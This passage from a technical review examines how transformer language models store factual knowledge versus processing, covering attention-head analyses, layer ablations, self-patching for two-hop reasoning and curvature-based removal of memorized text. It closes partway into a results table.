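Induction heads are a problem for this rule. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) describes how an induction head usually works in a pair with an earlier head. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada". The earlier head has already passed information about each token to the next position, and the induction head uses it to attend to "Lovelace" and copy that token. The induction head's OV matrix has to copy almost any token, including those in names that never occurred in training, so it carries out a procedure and needs no facts about Ada Lovelace.

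### How heads extract an attribute

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how a fact reaches the end of a prompt. The experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each with about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

The experimenters first prevented the last position from reading the subject's tokens in a block of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%, most strongly in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does. Part of the 60% drop occurred because these models depend heavily on the first token, which is often part of the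 subject. When the experimenters left that token readable, the largest drop was about 40%.

They then examined what the attention layers wrote at the last position. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output favoured the model's eventual answer over every other token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. At the attention layers where this happened, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads did more than pass on the most prominent attribute.

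However, the heads relied on information that other layers had added to the subject's vector. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-ranked tokens in that vector were words Wikipedia used in connection with the subject. Silencing ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88%, while silencing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. When the heads received subject vectors from early layers instead, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

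The average rank of 1,000 measures only what the output embedding can decode from the vector, so it does not show that the heads added the fact. "Apple" could already be in the vector in a form that the output embedding cannot decode, and the head's OV matrix could convert it into a score for the token "Apple".

### Reading an OV matrix through the vocabulary

To look for facts in the weights themselves, Geva and colleagues projected each head's OV matrix onto the vocabulary:

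1. Take the embedding of an input token, such as "iPod".
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if it gave all its attention to that bare token.
3. Take the dot product of the result with each token's output embedding, and rank the tokens by score.

If e_t is the embedding of the input token and u_a is the output embedding of a possible answer, the score is

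u_a · (W_O W_V e_t).

For one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring tokens for "iPod" included "Macintosh", "iPod", "Mac", "Apple" and "MacBook". The head's weight matrix therefore links the product to its maker before the model reads any prompt.

The researchers counted a fact as present in a head if the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for at least one token of the subject. Among cases where an attention layer had extracted the answer, they found such a head for 30.2% in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these facts were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. A few heads that extracted answers for many prompts contained hundreds of pairs, such as "Chicago" with "Illinois".

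These percentages need a comparison with chance, which the paper does not provide. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 25 heads. If their lists were random, a given answer would appear in at least one list about 0.5% of the time for each subject token. Across all 1,200 heads in the model, the figure would be about 21%. The chance rate therefore depends heavily on whether the search covered one layer or all of them.

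The iPod example has a different weakness. The list includes "iPod" itself, and a matrix that only copied its input would also give high scores to "iPod" and any tokens with similar embeddings, which may include "Apple". Evidence that the head stores the fact would have to show that it ranks "Apple" higher than plain copying does.

Other mappings are useful guesses rather than facts about a particular subject. One head links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". Another links the "van" in "Philippus van Limborch" to "Dutch" and "Amsterdam", as it presumably would for anyone with "van" in their name.

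The projection is also an approximation, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, because a head in layer 37 receives a vector that 36 earlier layers have altered, not a bare embedding. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses a related method that needs no input token. It splits the OV matrix into its main directions and lists the tokens most strongly associated with each. Both methods show which associations the matrix could produce, but not which ones the model uses.

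### Heads for subjects and heads for relations

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B and tested heads on the vectors they actually receive. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate how much each head's output adds directly to a particular token's score. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so one can also split its contribution between the subject and the relation.

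They called a head a subject head for a given relation if the subject's tokens contributed on average more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation's tokens. Relation heads showed the reverse, and mixed heads fell in between.

Subject heads responded to the subject whatever the question was. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball". Relation heads responded to the question instead, so when it was about sport they raised the scores of many sports, largely regardless of which athlete the prompt named. "Basketball" gets the highest score when the question is about Jordan's sport because both kinds of head raise its score. This resembles the construction in which an OV matrix stores one association for the subject and another for the relation, although in Pythia the subject heads read a vector that feed-forward layers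 have already added information to.

Chughtai and colleagues also tested OV matrices separately from QK matrices, by calculating what a head would write if it attended only to the last token of the subject. A head that extracted sports produced no sport for Stephen Hawking. One head specialized in basketball, while another extracted several kinds of facts about countries, including currencies and cities.

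A head that gives the right sport for many athletes may do so in one of two ways. Its OV matrix may contain a table of athletes and sports, or the feed-forward layers may have written each athlete's sport into the subject's vector in a common format, which the matrix converts into a token score. In the second case, the matrix processes facts supplied by the feed-forward layers, and it would also work for an athlete whose sport those layers learned later. Chughtai and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a linear map can decode facts from the subject's enriched vector. That makes conversion plausible, but it doesn't rule out a table in some heads.

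Relation heads are a better candidate for storing content in OV, because they produce a list of countries for almost any subject, and the model must store that list somewhere. But the vector for "country" passes through feed-forward layers before the heads read it, and those layers could have added the list.

The categories are approximate. The researchers wrote the dataset by hand and chose the tenfold threshold, and a slightly different threshold would move some heads from one group to another. They also saw early signs that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that relations differ in how concentrated their features are in individual heads. A relation's specificity, which the study approximates by the range of possible answers, predicted this concentration. An experiment on a single relation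 could therefore be misleading about how attention heads handle facts in general.

### Heads for the prompt and heads for memory

A language model can take an answer from its weights or from a document in the prompt. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that specialize in one of these sources. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

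The researchers scored each attention head in two situations. In the first, the prompt contained a document with a false answer, and the model gave that answer. In the second, there was no document, and the model answered correctly from memory. An attribution method traced the answer's score back through the network and assigned each head a share of it. The researchers then subtracted each head's average share in the second situation from its average share in the first. They called the 100 heads with the highest differences in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest parametric heads.

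Depending on the dataset and the type of question, removing 20 heads of the relevant kind from Llama lowered performance by 14% to 64%, and removing 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. Removing random heads had hardly any effect. The groups of heads also transferred to a second set of questions that the researchers had not used to select them.

The two kinds of heads were only partly separable. Removing parametric heads did little harm when the answer was in the document, and it slightly improved performance when the document contradicted the model's memory. But removing in-context heads also damaged answers from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that the model needs some of these heads to interpret the question.

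They supported this explanation by moving head outputs from one run to another. Some in-context heads, which they call task heads, carried information about what the question asked. The researchers saved these heads' outputs for a question about, for example, a birthplace, and inserted them into a run on another person's biography that contained no question. The models then gave the requested kind of information in 88–95% of cases, compared with 8–18% for random heads.

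Retrieval heads, another type of in-context head, copied text. The researchers hid the titles of poems in biographies and forced these heads to attend to them. The models reproduced the titles in 87–97% of cases. Since the same OV matrices could copy arbitrary titles, they must contain a fairly general copying procedure, which is direct evidence against the rule that OV matrices hold content.

The paper tested parametric heads by saving their outputs while the model completed a statement about one person, then inserting them into a question about someone else. Mistral then gave the first person's attribute 44% of the time, compared with 13% for random heads. For Gemma, the figures were 35% and 7%. These heads clearly carry facts about people. The experiment does not show that they store relational knowledge, as the paper describes, because a saved output contains whatever the head received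 from earlier layers as well as anything its own weights added.

The selection method also limits what we can conclude about separation. Because it ranks heads by a difference, it always produces 100 of each kind, even if most heads do some of both jobs. A head that contributed a lot in both situations would score close to zero and belong to neither group.

The labels "parametric" and "in-context" also don't correspond neatly to separate weights. Some newer models share keys and values among query heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each set, so a parametric head and an in-context head could use the same value matrix. They would differ only in which tokens they attend to and in how the output matrix uses the resulting values.

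### Heads that do both

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) described "memory heads" and "context heads" in the later layers of language models. It reported that removing context heads could raise a model's use of internal memory by 44.0%, and that removing memory heads could raise its use of the prompt by 38.5%.

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether such heads keep their roles when the prompt changes. They asked Gemma-2b for the capitals of countries after giving it either a single sentence that named the wrong city or a coherent paragraph that backed the false answer with supporting detail. The table shows how much removing each of four influential heads changed the probability of the false answer.

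| Head removed | Single false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect. With the single sentence, removing them made the model more likely to repeat the false answer, so they must have been helping the true one. With the paragraph, removing them made the false answer less likely. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although "memory head" would be a more natural name for a head whose removal favours the prompt.)

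The reversal is good evidence against giving a head a permanent label based on one kind of prompt. It is weaker evidence that the head's weights store facts, since a head that only passes information along could also support either answer, depending on what it receives. Removing a head also changes the inputs to later layers, which may account for part of the effect. The interventions interfered with each other. When the prompt contained a false paragraph, the probability of the true answer rose from 0.03 to 0.24 after Li and colleagues intervened on the three most effective components, but only to 0.14 after they intervened on ten.

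They also constructed a small model in which one head certainly does both jobs. It has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. For some inputs it has to recall the answer that belongs to a subject, and for others it has to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger. The OV matrix of the second head is

OV = C₃ Σ u_k e_kᵀ + C₄ Σ u_f(s) e_sᵀ.

The first sum copies each ordinary token k to the output, and the second maps each subject s to its answer f(s). The head's QK matrix also has two parts. The part with strength C₁ finds the token that came after the trigger. The part with strength C₂ makes the head attend to any subject, which requires a list of the subjects.

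In this head, knowledge and computation are not cleanly divided between OV and QK. OV contains a copying procedure as well as facts, and QK contains knowledge of which tokens are subjects, though under the swap test, that knowledge would count as part of the skill of reading a question. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent from zero produces such a head in a simplified version of the model, though they assumed that the first layer had already learned its part.

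If the input contains both a subject and a repeated trigger, the model recalls the fact when

exp(C₂) C₄ > exp(C₁) C₃,

and otherwise copies. Suppose C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2. The value for copying is about 7.4 and the value for recall is about 5.4, so the model copies. Raising C₄ to 3 increases the value for recall to about 8.2, and the model now gives the stored fact, although QK has not changed. The outcome depends on both matrices, and a change in the answer would not reveal which one had changed.

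*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found a similar difficulty in larger networks that process images and text. It examined cases in which an image contradicts a model's prior knowledge, such as a familiar object in the wrong colour, and describes early heads that route information and late heads that write the decision. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of the important heads' attention on the image was 19 to 24 percentage points higher when the model relied on the image than when it relied on prior knowledge. In PaliGemma, equally important heads attended to nearly the same positions in both cases, but the vectors at those positions changed. An attention pattern can therefore stay nearly the same while the source of the answer changes.

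### Why removing a head is not enough

If a model loses a fact when an attention head is removed, the head may have stored the fact or only helped retrieve it from elsewhere. Li and colleagues' toy model shows how such a result can mislead. Removing its first head stops the second from finding the token after the trigger. The second head then attends to the subject and recalls a fact instead of copying, even though its weights haven't changed.

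The same study shows that a trained model can fail to state facts that it still holds. With a coherent false paragraph in the prompt, Gemma-2b answered only 0.2% of questions correctly on average across six subject areas. Li and colleagues then ran the model once to save the outputs of a few selected heads, and a second time with scaled copies of those outputs added. Accuracy rose to 73.4%, close to the 78.1% it achieved without misleading text. They had selected the heads using only four examples about capitals, yet the intervention also restored correct answers about athletes, authors and companies. The selected heads are therefore unlikely to store all these facts. More probably, they influence whether the model answers from the prompt or from its stored knowledge.

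Redundancy can cause the opposite error. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found that an average of about two attention layers per prompt favoured the right answer. Removing a head from one of those layers may change little, even if the head stores the fact or normally delivers it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) includes redundancy in its general description of recall.

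To test whether an attention head affects where later heads attend, an experimenter can remove it and run the damaged model with the intact model's attention patterns. If the model produces the fact again, the removed head was helping later heads attend to the right positions. If not, the head either supplied content itself or carried it from elsewhere, and another test is needed to tell which.

Training a replacement OV matrix could distinguish these two possibilities. Suppose deleting one head's OV matrix destroys the model's recall of the sports that 1,000 athletes play. An experimenter could keep the head's attention pattern, freeze every other weight in the model, and train a new OV matrix on 500 of the athletes, then test whether the model names the right sports for the other 500.

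If the new matrix also succeeds with athletes outside its training set, the vectors that the head reads must still contain those athletes' sports, because the new matrix never saw them in training. In that case, the original matrix was at least partly moving information stored elsewhere. If the new matrix succeeds only with the athletes in its training set, the original may have stored the missing facts.

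The facts have to be arbitrary for this to work, because a new matrix could otherwise learn that "van" suggests "Dutch" and guess some answers that were not in its training examples. Running the same procedure on a model that never learned the facts would show how much guessing contributes. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because 500 examples may be too few to learn how earlier layers represent a sport. The experimenter could check this with a model whose feed-forward layers are known to hold the facts. If the new matrix fails there too, the test is too weak to identify a store.

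The experimenter could check the result with the swap test, by exchanging the head's value and output matrices between two versions of the model trained to associate the same athletes with different sports.

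## Do some layers hold knowledge and others reason?

Sorting weights by type of matrix has not cleanly separated memory from processing, so some researchers sort them by depth instead. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, and a model has to retrieve a fact before it can reason with it, so the lower layers might hold the facts and the higher ones do the reasoning. Causal tracing had its strongest effects in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, but it tested only recall, so it doesn't show whether knowledge and reasoning are in different layers.

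### Fast and slow answers

Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, borrow the psychological distinction between fast and slow thinking. They put the same multiple-choice questions to 15 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, in two ways. In the fast mode, the model answers immediately. In the slow mode, it reasons step by step before settling on an answer. If A is the share of correct answers, then

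knowledge = A_fast, and reasoning = A_slow − A_fast.

The second quantity is a net gain, because reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Qwen 7B answered 67.8% of questions correctly in the fast mode. Reasoning corrected 36.5% of its errors, a gain of 11.8 points, but changed 11.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones, a loss of 7.7 points. On average across the 15 models, reasoning raised scores by 19 points in mathematics and lowered them by 3 points in political science. Separate tests in mathematics and medicine showed a similar contrast.

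The subtraction separates answering directly from answering after writing out steps better than it separates knowledge from reasoning. A model can do some arithmetic without writing anything down, and the formula counts this as knowledge. Writing down one fact may also help the model recall another, and that improvement is counted as reasoning.

Yang and colleagues compared each layer's activations in the two modes, for both Qwen 7B and LLaMA 8B. They used centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when the inputs a layer represents similarly in one mode are also represented similarly in the other. The score stayed level through the lower layers and fell in the higher ones. They concluded that both modes retrieve knowledge in the lower layers and that the slow mode adds reasoning in the higher ones.

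This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The network processes the same question in both modes, which could explain the similarity in the lower layers. The last layers prepare the next token, so they should differ whenever that token is part of an answer in one mode and part of an explanation in the other. The slow mode also spreads its reasoning over many tokens, each of which passes through every layer. The experiment did not remove or change any part of the network, so it did not test whether either group of layers was necessary for knowledge or for reasoning.

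### Disabling recall and reasoning separately

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, did intervene. They mention three model families in their abstract but ran their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They used 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. A recall prompt might ask for the capital of France. A reasoning prompt might state that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe, then ask which continent Paris is in. They also used puzzles in which the model has to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences.

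The study measured the size of the activations and how widely each attention head spread its attention, both at the last token of each prompt. It reports that layers 0–6 mainly serve recall and layers 17–27 mainly serve reasoning. But its list of consistently specialized layers doesn't fit this description. The list has 15 recall layers, ranging from layer 3 to layer 25, and only three reasoning layers (1, 2 and 18).

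The interventions are stronger evidence:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

Each intervention damaged one ability and largely spared the other, as the criteria of necessity and specificity require. But the samples are very small. With 30 prompts, a drop of 15 percentage points equals four or five answers, and a drop of 2 points equals less than one answer. The figures must therefore be averages over repeated tests or measure something finer than right and wrong answers. Fartale and colleagues do not describe separate prompts for the interventions, so they may have selected and tested the components on the same prompts.

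The intervention also doesn't test the claim about depth, because the disabled components were a mixture of layers, heads and neurons. Zeroing all 15 recall layers would almost certainly have ruined both abilities. The reasoning prompts also supply the facts they require, so the experiment may partly distinguish between answering from memory and answering from the prompt.

### Removing one layer at a time

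Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They too conclude that knowledge depends on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones, but their MMLU results depended on how they scored the answers. When they compared the probabilities the model gave each answer option, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle or deep layers also lowered its score sharply. The questions required the same facts in both cases, so the deeper layers must have mattered for some other reason, such as producing coherent text.

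Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B caused some of the largest drops in performance on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. These layers are near the beginning, in the middle and at the end of the network, so they do not form a reasoning region. For Llama, the layers that mattered most were middle and deep in one version of the GSM8K experiment, but shallow and middle in another.

Song and colleagues also exchanged weights between Llama-3.1-8B and a version trained to reason like a stronger model. They replaced the attention output matrix in a single layer of the better reasoner with the original model's. This lowered accuracy by up to 6 percentage points in early and middle layers, and had less effect in later ones. If the reasoning skill were in the later layers, we would expect replacements there to have the larger effect. But the experiment exchanged only one matrix per layer, and some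 of the loss may come from a poor fit between the two models' weights.

Other studies of layer removal add to the disagreement. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing certain layers makes performance in mathematics or coding collapse, and that these layers differ between model families and tasks. In *DART-ing Through the Drift* (2026), pruning later layers often left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The paper's explanation is that later feed-forward layers hold more topic-specific knowledge, some of which interferes with the model's output. But the result could equally mean that these layers hold little the model needs.

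### Facts that a model knows but cannot use

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied a more specific kind of reasoning, in which a model combines two facts. They fine-tuned six models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer at most about 6% of questions about these facts.

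After fine-tuning on 1,000 biomedical facts, Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of them but correctly answered only 12.4% of questions that required combining two facts. One such question is which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos. Answering it requires combining the fact that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 with the fact that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. Dai and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Knowing–Using Gap.

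To investigate it, they developed self-patching, a form of activation patching that works as follows:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the two-step question, and save the activation at the first entity ("embryo") after every layer.
2. Run the same question again, but at one layer (the target) replace the activation at "embryo" with the one saved from another layer (the source).
3. Let the remaining layers run normally, and check whether the model answers "mecasermin".
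4. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

Self-patching can be applied to questions the model gets wrong, unlike causal tracing, which needs a successful run to copy from. Self-patching raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B on two-step questions from 12.4% to 50.4%. On the academic facts, accuracy rose from 6.8% to 31.0%. The most effective source layers were early or late in the network, and the most effective target layers were in the middle.

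Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning puts the new facts in early or late layers, where the model can use them for direct recall, but not in the middle layers, where multi-step reasoning takes place. Once the model recalls the training facts, its error is close to zero, so further training does little to bring them into the middle layers.

They also tracked models during training. Of 43 Qwen runs that eventually learned to answer the two-step question, 63% could answer it with some patch when they first memorized the facts, but only 5% could without one. So in most of these runs, the model contained something useful before it could use it unaided.

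### What self-patching can and cannot show

The 50.4% accuracy is an upper bound, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers and therefore 784 layer pairs, and they counted a question as recovered if any pair produced the right answer, even if different questions needed different pairs. This procedure requires knowing the right answer in advance, so no one could use it to answer a new question.

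Trying so many pairs also makes success by chance more likely. As a control, the experimenters inserted the activation of an unrelated entity, which raised accuracy only to 19.4%. But they copied it only into the layer it came from, so each question got just 28 attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time with 28 attempts and about 54% of the time with 784. Real attempts are far from independent, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but the control still had too few attempts for a fair comparison.

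Comparing token positions gives more convincing evidence. In a separate set of failed runs, patching the entity's position recovered 64% of answers, while patching a random position recovered 14%. So the entity's activation probably carries useful information, though the size of the overall gain is uncertain.

Self-patching also moves activations without changing any weights, so a successful patch doesn't show that the source layer's weights store the missing fact. Suppose an activation from layer 22 helps when inserted at layer 12. Layers 13 to 22 then process the entity a second time, starting from a vector that already contains the result of the first pass. This gives the model extra computation, and the weights that supply the fact may be in those middle layers. An activation from an early layer might contain little more than the entity's name, leaving later layers to look up the fact.

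### Training the layers to agree

Dai and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation. It makes the entity's activation halfway through the network resemble its activation three quarters of the way through. The training loss becomes

L = L_answer + λ ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²,

where h_mid and h_late are the two activations and λ sets the strength of the new term, which the experimenters average over the entity's tokens. They treat h_late as fixed, so this term changes only the layers up to the middle. The method uses the same two layers for every question and needs no patching afterwards, which avoids the problem of choosing a pair with the answer known.

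Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% for LLaMA-3.2-3B. It rose in all four models tested, each with at most 3 billion weights, while memorization stayed about the same.

A pilot experiment on Qwen2.5-3B complicates the explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 10.2%. Making layer 11 resemble layer 18 raised this to 15.3%, and making layer 18 resemble layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. So the benefit does not require moving information from a later layer to an earlier one. It may come from the layers representing an entity in more similar ways, so that weights at one depth can use vectors produced at another.

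### When one copy of a fact is not enough

Self-patching builds on a method from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The researchers could decode "John Lennon" from the activation at "Imagine" in early layers, and "Yoko Ono" in later layers, at the end of the prompt. Copying activations from later layers to earlier ones corrected the model's answers to between 32% and 66% of failed questions, depending on the model and the position, again with the best pair of layers chosen afterwards.

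Biran and colleagues infer that the later layers sometimes lack the knowledge needed for the second step. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this. A transformer can't return to an earlier layer while producing a token, so it seems to need a second copy of some facts in later layers, whereas an ordinary program can store each fact once and look it up twice. Writing down the intermediate answer removes the problem, as it does for facts stored in embeddings, because the next pass starts again at the first layer. Answers worked out in steps may therefore do better partly because they use the lower layers' knowledge more than once.

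Storing facts in the right order across layers is not enough for two-step reasoning, though. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts about couples and birthplaces. They trained the first fact of each pair into layers 0–12 and the second into layers 12–24, then trained all layers on example two-step questions. The model still performed close to chance on new combinations of facts. If order were the only obstacle, even a model with facts stored in random layers should have answered about half of the questions, because half of the pairs would happen to be in the right order.

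*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on an eight-layer toy transformer. The model learned every individual fact, but its two-step training questions used only some of them. It could answer a new two-step question only if the second fact was among those used in the two-step training questions. On single-fact questions, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers learned only to pass it on, not to look up a fact from an intermediate result.

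Two changes greatly improved the model's answers. One trained the upper layers on the missing facts, with activations as input instead of words. The other made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so the same weights could perform both lookups.

A model's failure on two-step questions doesn't always come from a problem with its stored knowledge. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu reports that models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a simple two-step question even when the prompt contained all the facts. The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned did succeed when both facts were in the prompt, so not all models have this difficulty.

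### Where the accounts conflict

Yang and colleagues place knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. Fartale and colleagues describe a similar division, though their list of specialized layers contradicts it. Dai and colleagues place newly learned facts in both early and late layers, with reasoning in between. The accounts therefore disagree about the late layers, which handle reasoning in the first two and hold knowledge in the third. Some work on removing memorized text also edits only three late layers.

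The studies conflict partly because "reasoning" means something different in each. In the first it means a written chain of steps, in the second it mostly means drawing conclusions from information in the prompt, and in the third it means combining two remembered facts. These tasks could well depend on different layers.

A more basic problem is that a layer can matter for a task without storing any of the knowledge the task requires. Every layer works on the output of the layers below it, so damage to layer 2 affects every later layer. A late layer can also be necessary because it turns an answer into the right token, as the upper layers did for single facts in the toy transformer.

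The wording of a prompt can also change which layers seem important. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt introduced the tower. The weights were the same, so the fact could not have moved. This supports the finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

Combining halves of two versions of the network could directly test where knowledge is stored. The hybrid would take its lower half from the version trained on set 1 and its upper half from the version trained further on set 2.

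Two-step questions would make the test more informative if both versions can answer them. Suppose Russ is married to Hay in set 1 and to Kim in set 2. Hay was born in Oslo in set 1 and in Lima in set 2, and Kim was born in Cairo in both. When asked where Russ's wife was born, the first version should answer Oslo and the second Cairo. If the lower half supplies the marriage and the upper half supplies the birthplace, the hybrid should answer Lima, which neither version would give.

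## Can memory be separated by direction in weight space?

A stored fact and a rule of grammar may depend on the same matrix, so sorting weights by layer or matrix type would not separate them. They could still depend on different directions within that matrix. A direction here is a rank-one piece of the matrix, an outer product u vᵀ with v as the key and u as the value.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products in infinitely many ways. The earlier rotation matrix was built from outer products with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it could also be built from two others with the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). A researcher therefore needs a rule for choosing the outer products and another for deciding which of them count as memory.

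*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, 2025) bases both rules on loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction.

### Ranking directions by curvature

For one feed-forward matrix W, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text. At each position, record x, the vector that enters W, and g, the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that output.
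2. Average x xᵀ over all positions to get the matrix A, and average g gᵀ to get the matrix G. These are the covariances of the inputs and the gradients (without subtracting the means).
3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Each eigenvector vⱼ of A has an eigenvalue μⱼ, which measures how strongly inputs vary in that direction. Each eigenvector uᵢ of G has an eigenvalue λᵢ, which does the same for gradients.
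4. Write W as the sum of all the pieces Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ.
5. Rank the pieces by λᵢμⱼ. Keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, such as 60%, and set the remaining Cᵢⱼ to zero.

The product λᵢμⱼ approximates curvature for the following reason. If W moves by a small amount ε along u vᵀ, its output changes by ε(v · x)u, and the loss on one token changes by roughly ε(g · u)(v · x). Curvature depends on the average square of this change. If the sizes of g · u and v · x are unrelated, the average square is

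ε² (uᵀGu)(vᵀAv),

which equals ε²λᵢμⱼ for a pair of eigenvectors. This shortcut is called K-FAC, or Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, and its usual notation is G ⊗ A. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to make training more efficient. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an exact calculation would need a table of a trillion numbers, while A and G together have two million.

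The gradients in step 1 use next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, so the procedure does not need labelled data.

If λ takes the values 10 and 1 and μ takes the values 8 and 1, their four products are 80, 10, 8 and 1, and the largest makes up 81% of the total. Keeping 60% of the curvature would remove three of the four pieces, so we can't tell from the threshold how much of the matrix survives.

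The ranking also does not use the coefficients Cᵢⱼ. Like the trace formula of Kwon and colleagues, it selects directions without accounting for how the matrix acts on them.

### Why memorized text looks flat

Merullo and colleagues remove the directions with low curvature, although earlier studies would suggest that memory lies in the directions with high curvature. Those studies found that individual memorized examples are sharp. If a model has memorized a passage exactly, a small change to the relevant weights can break the recitation and greatly increase the loss on that passage.

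A direction that matters to only a few examples can look flat because the curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for every example, while another has a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest. The second direction's average is 0.1, so it looks ten times flatter than the first, even though it is a thousand times sharper for that one passage.

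The sharp directions of different examples are better described as diluted in the average. Merullo and colleagues write that they largely cancel, but this measure of curvature is an average of squares, which cannot cancel because none of them are negative.

Dilution depends on how often the model uses a direction. If the passage made up one in 500 of the examples, its direction would have an average curvature of 2 and would rank above the shared one. The method would then keep it, even though it would still be a memory. The ranking therefore measures how much a direction matters across the data. This matches the division between memory and processing only if memories are rarely used and processing is not, which is plausible for many facts.

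Curvature can also be a poor guide to individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, measured curvature with respect to the inputs instead of the weights. This measure could indicate the stage at which a model began memorizing, but not how many copies it made of a particular training image.

### What the edit removed

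Merullo and colleagues tested their method on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training data is public. They collected 1,000 training passages that the model had memorized, meaning it could continue a 64-token opening with the correct next 48 tokens. They used half of these to tune the edit and half to test it. They also used 512 historical quotations only for testing, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each.

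Before editing anything, they compared how strongly different directions responded to memorized passages and to other text. At the input to the feed-forward part of layer 22, the 50% of directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text. The 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. They had predicted this pattern, but the difference is one of degree, because both groups responded to both kinds of text.

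The edit changed the gate matrix and the "up" matrix, which expands the input, in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. It kept 60% of the curvature. The table compares it with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet is an unlearning method that uses a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to zero. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and ranks them by size, without using any data. The SVD edit removes the smallest pieces.

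| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Unseen quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
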